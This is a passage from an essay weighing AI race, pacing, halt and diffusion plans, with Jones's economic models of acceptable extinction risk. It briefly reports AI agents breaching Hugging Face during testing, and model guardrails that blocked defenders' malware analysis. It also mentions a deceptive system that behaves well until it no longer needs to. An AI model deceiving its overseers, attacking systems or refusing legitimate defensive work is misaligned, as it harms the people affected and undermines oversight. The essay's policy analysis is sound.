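Both kinds of race plan assume that rivals will not stop, which is a factual claim. Even Bauschard (2026), a critic of Amodei, accepts in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But supporters of a halt want both countries to stop and to check on each other, so supporters of a race have to show that China would refuse that offer or cheat. There is little evidence about this, partly because the White House has shown little interest in making the offer. The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) only days after Trump met Xi Jinping, though Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

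Technology companies also benefit from the belief that China will never stop. Transformer describes how they use the race with China to argue for military partnerships and lighter regulation. The belief may still be true, but their interest in it is a reason to ask for evidence from people who don't profit from it.

The argument depends on another factual claim, that a lead gives lasting power. Amodei imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, including 10 million on military strategy and 10 million on making drones. He writes that a war between a country with this technology and one three years behind could be like Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all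 of these, Americans could hardly assume they would still control it.

His objection is strongest against the full-speed plan. Amodei can answer that he wants to slow down so that people keep control. But Amodei's example uses a three-year lead, and the real lead seems closer to six months. Six months would be decisive only if AI were improving itself about as fast as Aschenbrenner expected, and Amodei wants to prevent such rapid self-improvement. Being first would matter less if his speed limits worked everywhere, but China might take the lead if only democracies obeyed them.

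Even if a lead in AI does bring lasting power, the case for racing depends on the leader's rule being better than the rival's. That is mainly a value judgment, although it includes a forecast of how each government would behave. Transformer quotes Andreessen calling Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Someone could share his low opinion of the Chinese government and still think extinction would be worse than Chinese dominance.

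Ana and Ben can show how much this matters. Suppose China will build superintelligence even if the United States stops. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if China has no competitor. If the United States races and wins, it is 12%, because the competition leaves less time for safety. A good American superintelligence still scores +1 and today's world 0. Let w be the score of a good Chinese superintelligence, and L the size of the loss in a catastrophe, as before. Racing is then better when

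w < (0.88 − 0.02 × L) / 0.9

For Ben, whose L is 2.33, this gives 0.93, so he would race if he thought the Chinese outcome even 8% less good than the American one. For Ana, whose L is 99, it gives −1.2, so she would race only if she thought Chinese success would leave the world far worse than it is today. They agree on every probability, and could agree that American leadership would be better, yet still disagree about racing. If racing added nothing to the risk, both would race whenever they preferred the American outcome even slightly. Setting w also raises the moral question of how far citizens may favour their own country.

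Amodei does not assume that an American victory would be a victory for democracy. He worries that both governments and companies could use AI to seize power. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic policing and require courts and legislatures to oversee those used abroad. His coalition would be open to any country that met its standards, and ideally the whole world would join. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that this is still too narrow if the risks are as large as he believes, and that a body with wider legitimacy should have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. Countries outside the coalition would be exposed to its mistakes but have no part in its decisions.

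The last assumption is that people will die if AI's benefits are delayed. How many is a factual question, but how much those deaths should count against the risk is a value judgment. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If his forecast is right, many people who could have been cured will die during a long halt.

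The medical argument is a reason to build AI soon, but it does not show that any particular country should be first. A patient gains as much from a drug discovered in Shanghai as from one discovered in San Francisco, as long as the country that has the drug shares it. Amodei also points out that drugs typically spend 7 to 8 years with regulators in the United States or Europe, and he would like faster approvals. Part of the wait for new medicines therefore does not depend on how quickly companies build superintelligence. He already accepts some delay for the sake of safety, so he does not treat the medical argument as overriding. How much delay a given reduction in risk would justify depends partly on whether future people count morally.

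### What supporters of a halt would accept

People who argue for reaching advanced AI first often cite democracy, national security and medical progress, all of which a supporter of a halt can also value. The two sides disagree about giving up the American lead, as the MIRI draft agreement would require. Someone who values the lead only as protection could accept losing it, as long as the agreement also stopped China. But someone who wants American dominance for its own sake would lose out even if the agreement worked perfectly. Trump's remarks are consistent with either attitude.

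Amodei's position seems closer to the first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice because developers' choices change the odds of disaster, and he thinks the right choices could make the risk "very small". If Scher and colleagues believed that, they would have much less reason to demand a halt. But Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and they call a 10% chance unacceptable. Unless he expects his proposals to greatly reduce that chance, he is accepting a risk that they would not.

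### Critics of pacing

Elliot Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Amodei's plan is too slow. He thinks the race can be won either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the free, downloadable models that everyone else builds on, and that pacing threatens both. Open models can't meet a requirement that their owners be able to withdraw them, and China is already ahead in the market for open models. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open model, three billion times in six months.

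Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills in Congress on chip controls. His reply answers Leavy's worry about superintelligence only if the controls work. On open models, Amodei has argued that AI is much more like nuclear weapons than like an export industry, so he would not count a large number of downloads as winning. Leavy's two routes also conflict, because if an American company gave away its best model, Chinese labs could download it too.

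Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but does not trust AI companies to design the rules for their own industry. He points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and would benefit from each of its proposals. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. If they earn much less than the engineers they work beside, many will end up applying for jobs at the company, but the money to match those engineers' pay may come from people with a stake in the company's success. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they have power because governments require banks to admit them.

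Amodei's second essay, published after Karpf wrote, answers part of this objection. Amodei now wants Congress to require the evaluators by law. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he also says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. These are real concessions, because they expose Anthropic to rules and lawsuits it can't control, but they don't settle who would pay the evaluators. An idea from Amodei's June essay might do more to meet Karpf's objection. A government agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, could test the models itself and block the release of those that fail.

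## The case for letting AI spread and adapting to it

Supporters of a diffusion plan doubt that an agency with the power to block models would prevent dangerous abilities from spreading for long. Many organisations know how to build capable models, and training keeps getting cheaper. Supporters would rather work on making hospitals, power grids and laboratories harder to attack, and let people learn where AI helps and where it fails by using it.

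The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed work and the economy profoundly but gradually. They doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, because they see no useful sense in which an AI system would be more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

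### Slow adoption as a brake

They argue that AI affects the world in four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to fit them. Each step has its own speed limits, and a better model does little to speed up the last two. Electric dynamos became common, but they did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rebuilt their factories around production lines.

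The early figures for AI look similar. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day.

Supporters of letting AI spread expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly repeating a doctor's diagnosis.

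Slow adoption would also help against misaligned AI. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory. This argument works for clumsy systems but not for the clever one Kokotajlo fears, which would behave well until it no longer needed to. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and say developers can catch it by looking inside a system and using other AI. They admit that how much this helps depends on the system's design and on further research into how to interpret its inner workings.

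### Resilience, competition and trial and error

Resilience is a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to prevention because a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. A request for a persuasive email, for example, doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would rely on spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. They would guard against bioweapons by screening for dangerous purchases.

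They sort resilience policies into four groups:

- protecting democratic institutions, such as a free press;
- building expertise in government and requiring AI developers to be open about their systems;
- setting up early-warning systems and defences against known risks;
- promoting competition, including through open models, and dividing oversight among many regulators.

They think the first three groups of measures would help whatever AI becomes, while the fourth would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue the fourth "cautiously" and be ready to change course.

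Supporters of letting AI spread value competition partly because, if most applications run on one model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. But competition is less useful against harm that one bad system could cause alone, because with more developers, someone is more likely to build one.

Diffusion also relies on people learning from failures. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. People can learn this way only if they survive the failures. Suppose AI causes 20 serious failures over several decades, and society has a 99% chance of recovering from each. The chance of recovering from all of them is 0.99^20, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% risk of catastrophe. Ben, whose risk cutoff is 30%, would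 still choose diffusion over a perfectly safe halt. Ana, whose cutoff is 1%, would want about a 99.95% chance of recovering from each failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject basing policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They would instead choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. Open models do not clearly meet that standard, since they acknowledge that such models could make a superintelligence harder to control.

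### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes superintelligence more seriously. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he calls AI "fundamentally different from other tech", though he thinks delaying technology is very harmful. In *d/acc* (2025), he describes his alternative as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to develop technology faster, but favour the kinds that help defenders more than attackers.

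They should also favour technology that spreads power, so that a small elite does not decide what is right for everyone. Buterin compares the defence he wants to that of democratic Switzerland, and contrasts it with that of feudal lords, who protected people inside their castles but required them to obey. His examples of progress include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. Clean air is almost purely defensive, because it protects people from both natural and engineered viruses and is hard to use as a weapon.

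Buterin has applied the same idea to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, in which a misaligned superintelligence kills nearly everyone. He accepts its timeline for the sake of argument but says that killing everyone through biotechnology, hacking or persuasion would be "far from a slam dunk" against good defences. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a reply to Buterin, objects that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can think of, and that the defences would themselves come from AI. The second point is a serious problem for d/acc. Having many AI systems design the defences would help only if they were not all misaligned in the same way.

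### Krier and the AI Futures Project

Séb Krier, who works for an AI lab and once worked for the British government, criticized Plan A in July 2026. The AI Futures Project quotes his nine objections at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026). Krier thinks that trial and error is still the best approach to most risks and that Plan A decides too much in advance. He says forcing companies to publish their algorithms would discourage them from inventing better ones. He also thinks researchers learn about safety by building AI, and writes that if they had paused at GPT-2, a language model from 2019, "we would be in a far worse place."

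He is especially worried about the state. He argues that past horrors came more often from governments than from commerce, and that officials could abuse the tools Plan A would give them to monitor and shut down computing. He also rejects what he calls the "Sand God" view of AI, in which superintelligence arrives as a single entity with drives of its own.

The AI Futures Project replies that Plan A allows more trial and error, because it gives society ten extra years to experiment, while the other plans would give it a few months at most. Plan A's main pause would also come when AI was far more capable than GPT-2. The AI Futures Project counts discouraging new algorithms as an advantage. It adds that the president can already commandeer AI companies or block their exports, and that published research would let the public check what officials do.

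The AI Futures Project has the better argument about trial and error if AI progresses as quickly as the project expects, because people need time to learn from one failure before they face a larger one. Its answer about government power is weaker. One commenter on the reply points out that exercising the existing powers would use up a lot of a president's political capital and might fail in court. An agreement that made monitoring routine would remove some of those obstacles.

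In the same discussion, one of Plan A's authors says that nearly all the disagreement follows from whether AI much smarter than humans is "real or not". This seems partly right. The journalist Timothy Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people, like him, who don't. Mowshowitz says that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose Plan A. But another commenter firmly expects superintelligence and is still sceptical of the plan, and Krier says his view is "not about capabilities".

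### The factual premises in 2026

The case for diffusion depends on three factual claims: adoption is slow, people can recover from failures, and defence can keep up with attack.

The evidence on jobs still supports the view that adoption is slow. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, used more than 250 AI models but had hired 55% more radiologists since 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI was still a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote that Thompson agreed with them about the economy, because American unemployment was below 5% and employment was rising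 even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI, but that he thought the dangers were abnormal enough to justify banning the sale of some products.

Slow adoption has turned out to protect much less against those dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves stress that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that AI's risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a clear counterexample, because it happened during testing, before any customer had adopted the agents (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*).

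AI companies can also use their own models for research without waiting for the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation in AI research to increase gradually, which is hard to reconcile with the sudden speed-up that Amodei describes. They don't think self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because it would still face obstacles in the outside world. But they concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a May 2026 post in their newsletter, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues acknowledged "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They also questioned Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, which turned out to be thousands of lines long.

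People have recovered from the failures so far. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company replaced stolen credentials, tightened access to its computers and improved its alarms. This shows that a company could recover from an attack by the agents of July 2026, but it is weak evidence about whether one could recover from an attack by much more capable agents.

The evidence on defence is mixed. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that AI agents carried out the whole intrusion, and that AI also helped Hugging Face detect and reconstruct it. When Hugging Face asked leading models for help, their safety guardrails blocked the analysis of malicious code, so the company turned to GLM, a Chinese open model. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that restricting models could leave defenders without the tools they need, as happened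 here.

They are now less confident that the transition will go well. In their May 2026 essay, they say AI may upset the balance between attack and defence, as early computer worms did for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so they argue that restrictions could give defenders only a few more months. But that is also very little time to protect every hospital. They describe governments' work on resilience as "underwhelming" and blame slow, overloaded policymaking. Diffusion therefore depends on governments doing things they have so far failed to do, although its supporters often call a halt politically unrealistic.

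### If people could not recover from failures

Even if all three factual claims were true, they would not justify diffusion on their own. A government that could recover from AI failures might still prefer to control AI centrally. Supporters of diffusion also value pluralism, distrust concentrated power and want local people to make their own choices. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that people with very different values can accept, and would usually leave control with the people who use AI rather than with governments or developers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, separates objections about facts from objections about values. It first lists reasons the plan would fail by its own standards, then reasons it would destroy things the critic personally cares about.

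Buterin's choice between diffusion and a temporary halt depends largely on the empirical question of whether people could recover from the failures. If they could not, he would probably accept a slowdown. Bitcoinist quotes him as saying that he would want "a global 'soft pause' button on industrial-scale hardware" if he became convinced that legal liability was not enough. The most powerful AI chips would need weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep running. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

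Krier already makes an exception for "a narrow set of risks such as biosecurity", where he accepts precautionary measures. If he came to believe that AI in general carried the same kind of risk, he would have the same reason to accept precaution there. But he might still reject Plan A if he thought it would be just as hard to recover from a state abusing its control over AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor say most clearly what would prove them wrong. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), which they wrote with the *AI 2027* team, discusses "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans. If companies develop and deploy it within a decade, the statement says, the normal technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". Narayanan and Kapoor do not say which plan they would support in that case, but they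 already accept that limiting access to powerful AI might help to contain a superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor might still disagree with supporters of a halt about how much proof a government needs before imposing one. In their 2025 essay, they argue that a state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A halt could meet that standard if nearly everyone could see that an AI failure would be permanent. But suppose Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with Scher and colleagues that the risk of permanent catastrophe was 10%, while many other reasonable people thought it was close to zero. Scher and colleagues would call for a halt immediately, but Narayanan and Kapoor could consistently say that the government was not yet justified in imposing one.

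## How large a risk of extinction is acceptable

Ana's 1% and Ben's 30% risk cutoffs came from weights made up for illustration. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, tried to derive a cutoff from the assumptions economists already use to value income and safety. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks how much risk of extinction a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept in return for faster growth. The paper later appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

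### Growth against survival

In Jones's simplest model, people can switch on an advanced AI and leave it running for as long as they like. Each year it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a probability δ that everyone dies. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. The planner chooses T to maximise

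expected welfare = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

N is the population and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts future welfare. The utility u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from a year of consuming c, and death has a utility of zero.

Suppose the planner is deciding whether to run the AI for one more year. The gain is a rise in consumption of g, and the cost is a probability δ of losing every future year of life. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

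v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption, and v is about 6.

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is no greater than g. The planner should therefore stop when

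v(c) = g/δ

In this version of the model, the acceptable risk does not depend on how many people there are (N) or how much the future counts (ρ). Both cancel out because the growth and the possible loss affect the same people for the same length of time.

With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10. The planner runs the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six. How long this takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones uses a standard formula:

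u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

He sets the constant ū so that v is 6 today. If γ is 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and wellbeing can never rise above ū. With today's consumption set to 1, today's wellbeing is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better.

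This difference in curvature determines how much risk is acceptable. With log utility, v is 6 + log c, so it reaches 10 only after consumption has grown about 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. When γ is 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption is 57% higher.

| γ | Growth in consumption | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
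|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on at any of these values of γ. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", and nobody could reliably tell a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one. A small change in the forecast could therefore move someone with log utility from running the AI for 40 years to banning it.

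People with the same γ can also accept different levels of risk because some are richer. When γ is 2, an American with average consumption would switch on the AI at any yearly risk below about 1.7%. Someone who consumes half as much would do so below 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much only below about 0.8%. The poorer person accepts more risk because they have more to gain from growth, not because they care less about staying alive.

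### A single gamble

Jones's second model is closer to the choice between building superintelligence and banning it. The planner decides once. If the planner goes ahead, everyone dies immediately with probability δ, and otherwise people enjoy faster growth forever and perhaps longer lives. The highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with successful AI)

This is the same as Ana's and Ben's risk cutoff. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. In the model, successful AI brings either 10% growth or a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite at once. It may also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years.

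| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because wellbeing soon approaches a ceiling. With log utility, wellbeing has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing", and most economists who study the question use values of γ above 1.

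Medicine affects the cutoff far more than money does in these results. Someone who lives for 200 years instead of 100 gains 100 years that are as good as the first 100. Halving the death rate therefore raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2. Nick Bostrom, who counts years of life for people already alive, gets a cutoff as high as 97%.

Ben's cutoff of 30% therefore need not come from a high tolerance for risk. A planner whose γ is 2 has almost the same cutoff if she expects AI to double lifespans, but she would refuse any risk above about 5% if she expected it only to make people richer. Some of the apparent disagreement about how much risk to accept may be about how much AI will extend people's lives.

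The results are also sensitive to fairly small changes in γ. At 1.5, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10% for fast growth without longer lives, which is the risk that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider 1.5 reasonable, but their cutoff at that value is only 0.28%, even though they assume 30% growth. (Their text prints 0.0028%, but their table gives 0.0028 as a fraction.) They get 45% with log utility and about 0.001% with γ at 2.

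Their cutoffs are so low mainly because they put a much higher value on life than Jones does. Their results fit a calculation in which people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they need to survive. At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 years' consumption, compared with Jones's six. Jones's figure is much closer to the value implied by the extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs. With 30% growth and the same curvature, his formula gives a cutoff of about 14%.

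Estimates of γ from ordinary behaviour probably can't settle the question. Growiec and Prettner admit that economists use γ to describe how people spread their spending over time, and that humanity's willingness to risk extinction might be quite different. A person who saves carefully for retirement could consider a 5% risk of human extinction either outrageous or worth taking.

### Giving the future more weight

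In Jones's model, caring more about the distant future lowers the acceptable risk of extinction only if AI does not lengthen lives. The model's overall discount rate is the planner's impatience minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Jones gives later generations more weight by lowering impatience minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%. For infinite consumption without longer lives, this lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% when γ is 3. The cutoff approaches zero as the overall discount rate does, because extinction would destroy an endless future in which people would have become rich anyway.

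If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in discounting raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2% when γ is 2. After this change, the overall discount rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. At those rates, an endless series of equally good years is worth about 180 such years without AI and 2,000 with it. A 9% chance of the future with AI is therefore roughly as good as the certainty of the future without it.

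This surprising reversal depends on several assumptions:

- The planner adds up everyone's welfare, so a larger population counts as a gain in itself.
- The birth rate stays the same when people live longer, so the population grows faster forever. Jones also tries a version in which the same number of people are born each year and lives become twice as long, and there the highest acceptable risk is 50%.
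- The discount rate with AI is extremely close to zero. If impatience and births exactly cancelled out, the cutoff for infinite consumption with halved mortality would be about 52% instead of 91%.
- Without AI, the death rate never improves.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept when choosing between actual plans. Supporters of a temporary halt want humanity to build AI later, when it is safer, and medicine would also advance in the meantime. If they are right, waiting a century means losing a century of longer lives, a very small loss compared with an endless future. Someone who gives future people full weight then has a strong reason to wait, even if Jones's result is correct for a choice between AI now and AI never.

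### What waiting could buy

Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out safety research. It may be best to delay AI until researchers can't reduce the risk any further, and only then ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Tom Houlden's forum post *‘The AI Dilemma’* adds this possibility to the first model, along with economic growth of 2% a year while the AI is off. The added growth alone makes a planner more cautious. With nearly log utility, 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the optimal time to keep the AI running falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%. With some other settings, the planner no longer switches the AI on.

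Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming growth of 30% under AI. The pause improves welfare only if γ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. At best it raises the value of the future by 3.27%, and in the other cases the delay loses more welfare than the lower risk gains. Pausing helps the less cautious planner more because a cautious planner would run the AI only briefly in any case, and so gains less from making each year safer.

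Longer pauses can reduce the risk further. If the yearly risk falls by about 10% for every year of waiting, a 5-year pause reduces it from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. Houlden first found that long pauses were worthwhile only under fairly narrow conditions, but in August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and the corrected version favours pausing in more cases. He also warns that a pause makes AI safer only if people use the time for safety work. His results therefore depend mostly on how quickly that work reduces the risk, which is a factual question.

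In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% from Covid-19. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the cases he examines, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified, even if future generations count for nothing. So people with different cutoffs for acceptable risk should be able to agree on spending much more on safety, as long as the money does reduce the risk.

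### Everyone dying together

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person faces the same 10% risk either way. Jones admits that many people would disagree. If 10% of people died, the survivors could mourn them, have children and rebuild, but extinction would leave nobody to do these things.

Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary explanation for this intuition. A family or a species can make up for individual deaths by having more children, but it cannot recover from the death of all its members at once. They conclude that people may be willing to take larger risks with their own lives than humanity should take with its survival. This explanation does not show that the intuition is right, but the loss of everything survivors could have done is a separate reason to accept it.

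If someone considers a shared catastrophe twice as bad as Jones does, the cutoff of 4.9% falls to about 2.5%, and the cutoff of 29% for AI that halves mortality falls to about 17%. Someone would have to consider extinction about 40 times as bad as Jones does to get from 29% down to Ana's 1%. People who think extinction would also prevent a vast number of future lives may well accept a multiplier that large.

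### Limits for aircraft and nuclear plants

Safety regulators use much lower limits than any of Jones's cutoffs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives two examples. American aviation guidance says failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

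A 10% risk of extinction spread over ten years is about 1% a year, which is 100 times the higher British limit and 10,000 times the lower one. At the higher limit, someone who lived beside a nuclear plant for 50 years would face a total risk of about 0.5%. Jones's cutoff for fast growth, when γ is 2, is almost ten times that.

A supporter of building AI can reply that these limits protect people who gain little from any particular plant and could get their electricity elsewhere. Patients accept much larger risks from surgery because their illness is more dangerous than the operation. In Jones's model, 1% of people die every year without AI. If AI halved that rate, it would remove a yearly risk 50 times as large as the higher nuclear limit. This is a good reply if AI really would save that many lives and there is no safer way to save them. It is a much weaker defense of taking the risk for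 faster growth alone.

Many regulators also require companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", a rule that doesn't depend on choosing a number. Companies must keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the added safety. If an AI company could lower a 5% risk of catastrophe to 2% by waiting two years, it would have to wait unless it could show that the delay was too great a burden, and even Ben might think it should wait.

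AI companies have been reluctant to state a limit on the risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's safety policy a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance. The policy describes dangerous abilities, such as giving a non-expert enough help to make a biological weapon, but it does not give the probability of disaster at which the company would stop. The reviewers want companies to state their maximum acceptable risk, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that continues thinks the risk is low or is willing to accept a high one.

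### Precaution

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where nobody can estimate a danger well. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection when damage could be serious or irreversible. Amodei could accept this and still oppose a halt. A stronger version forbids a dangerous activity until the people who want to do it have shown that it is safe. The MIRI draft agreement is close to this, because it would keep the ban until experts agreed that alignment methods work.

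Someone who favours the strong version can object that Jones's calculation is fragile. If the right policy changes completely when the yearly risk goes from 1% to 2%, and nobody can tell which figure is correct, then going ahead relies on a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust estimates of AI risk, but they conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such estimates. Uncertainty about the probability therefore does not favour any plan until people decide which side has to prove its case.

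The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that the strong version of the precautionary principle would forbid every option, because there are usually risks on both sides. A halt might lead to a war over enforcement or a permanent dictatorship, and nobody can prove that it would not. The best answer is that governments can lift a ban but cannot reverse extinction. Houlden mentions this advantage of pausing, but neither his model nor Jones's includes it. The argument works well for a pause of a few years but less well for decades of worldwide surveillance, which might itself become hard to undo.

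The strong version also requires a numerical limit on risk. No developer could show that a superintelligence had zero chance of causing a catastrophe, so governments would have to decide how small a chance counts as safe. Precaution is a reason for them to demand better evidence and lean towards caution, but they would still have to choose between something like Ana's 1% and the British nuclear limit.

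### Consent

Some people object to weighing the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction at all. A surgeon may not perform an operation with a 5% risk of death on someone who has refused it, even if it would probably lengthen that person's life. Companies that build superintelligence would similarly be imposing a risk of death on more than eight billion people, most of whom nobody has asked. On this view, Jones's planner makes a moral mistake by adding up gains and losses as if one person could accept the risk for everyone else.

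The people who decide may also be unusually willing to take risks. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the decision will fall to a few political leaders and company heads with "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". They add that even leaders who dislike the risk may feel forced by competitors to take it.

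If consent meant that every person had to agree, however, almost nothing would be allowed. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and power stations pollute everyone's air. People generally accept this because the risks are small and nearly everyone benefits from cars and electricity. Supporters of AI could say the same about superintelligence, which might make everyone richer and healthier. But a 5% risk of death is not small, and some people would be worse off taking it even if people gained on average. A healthy person with a high income may reasonably refuse a gamble that a poor or sick person would welcome.

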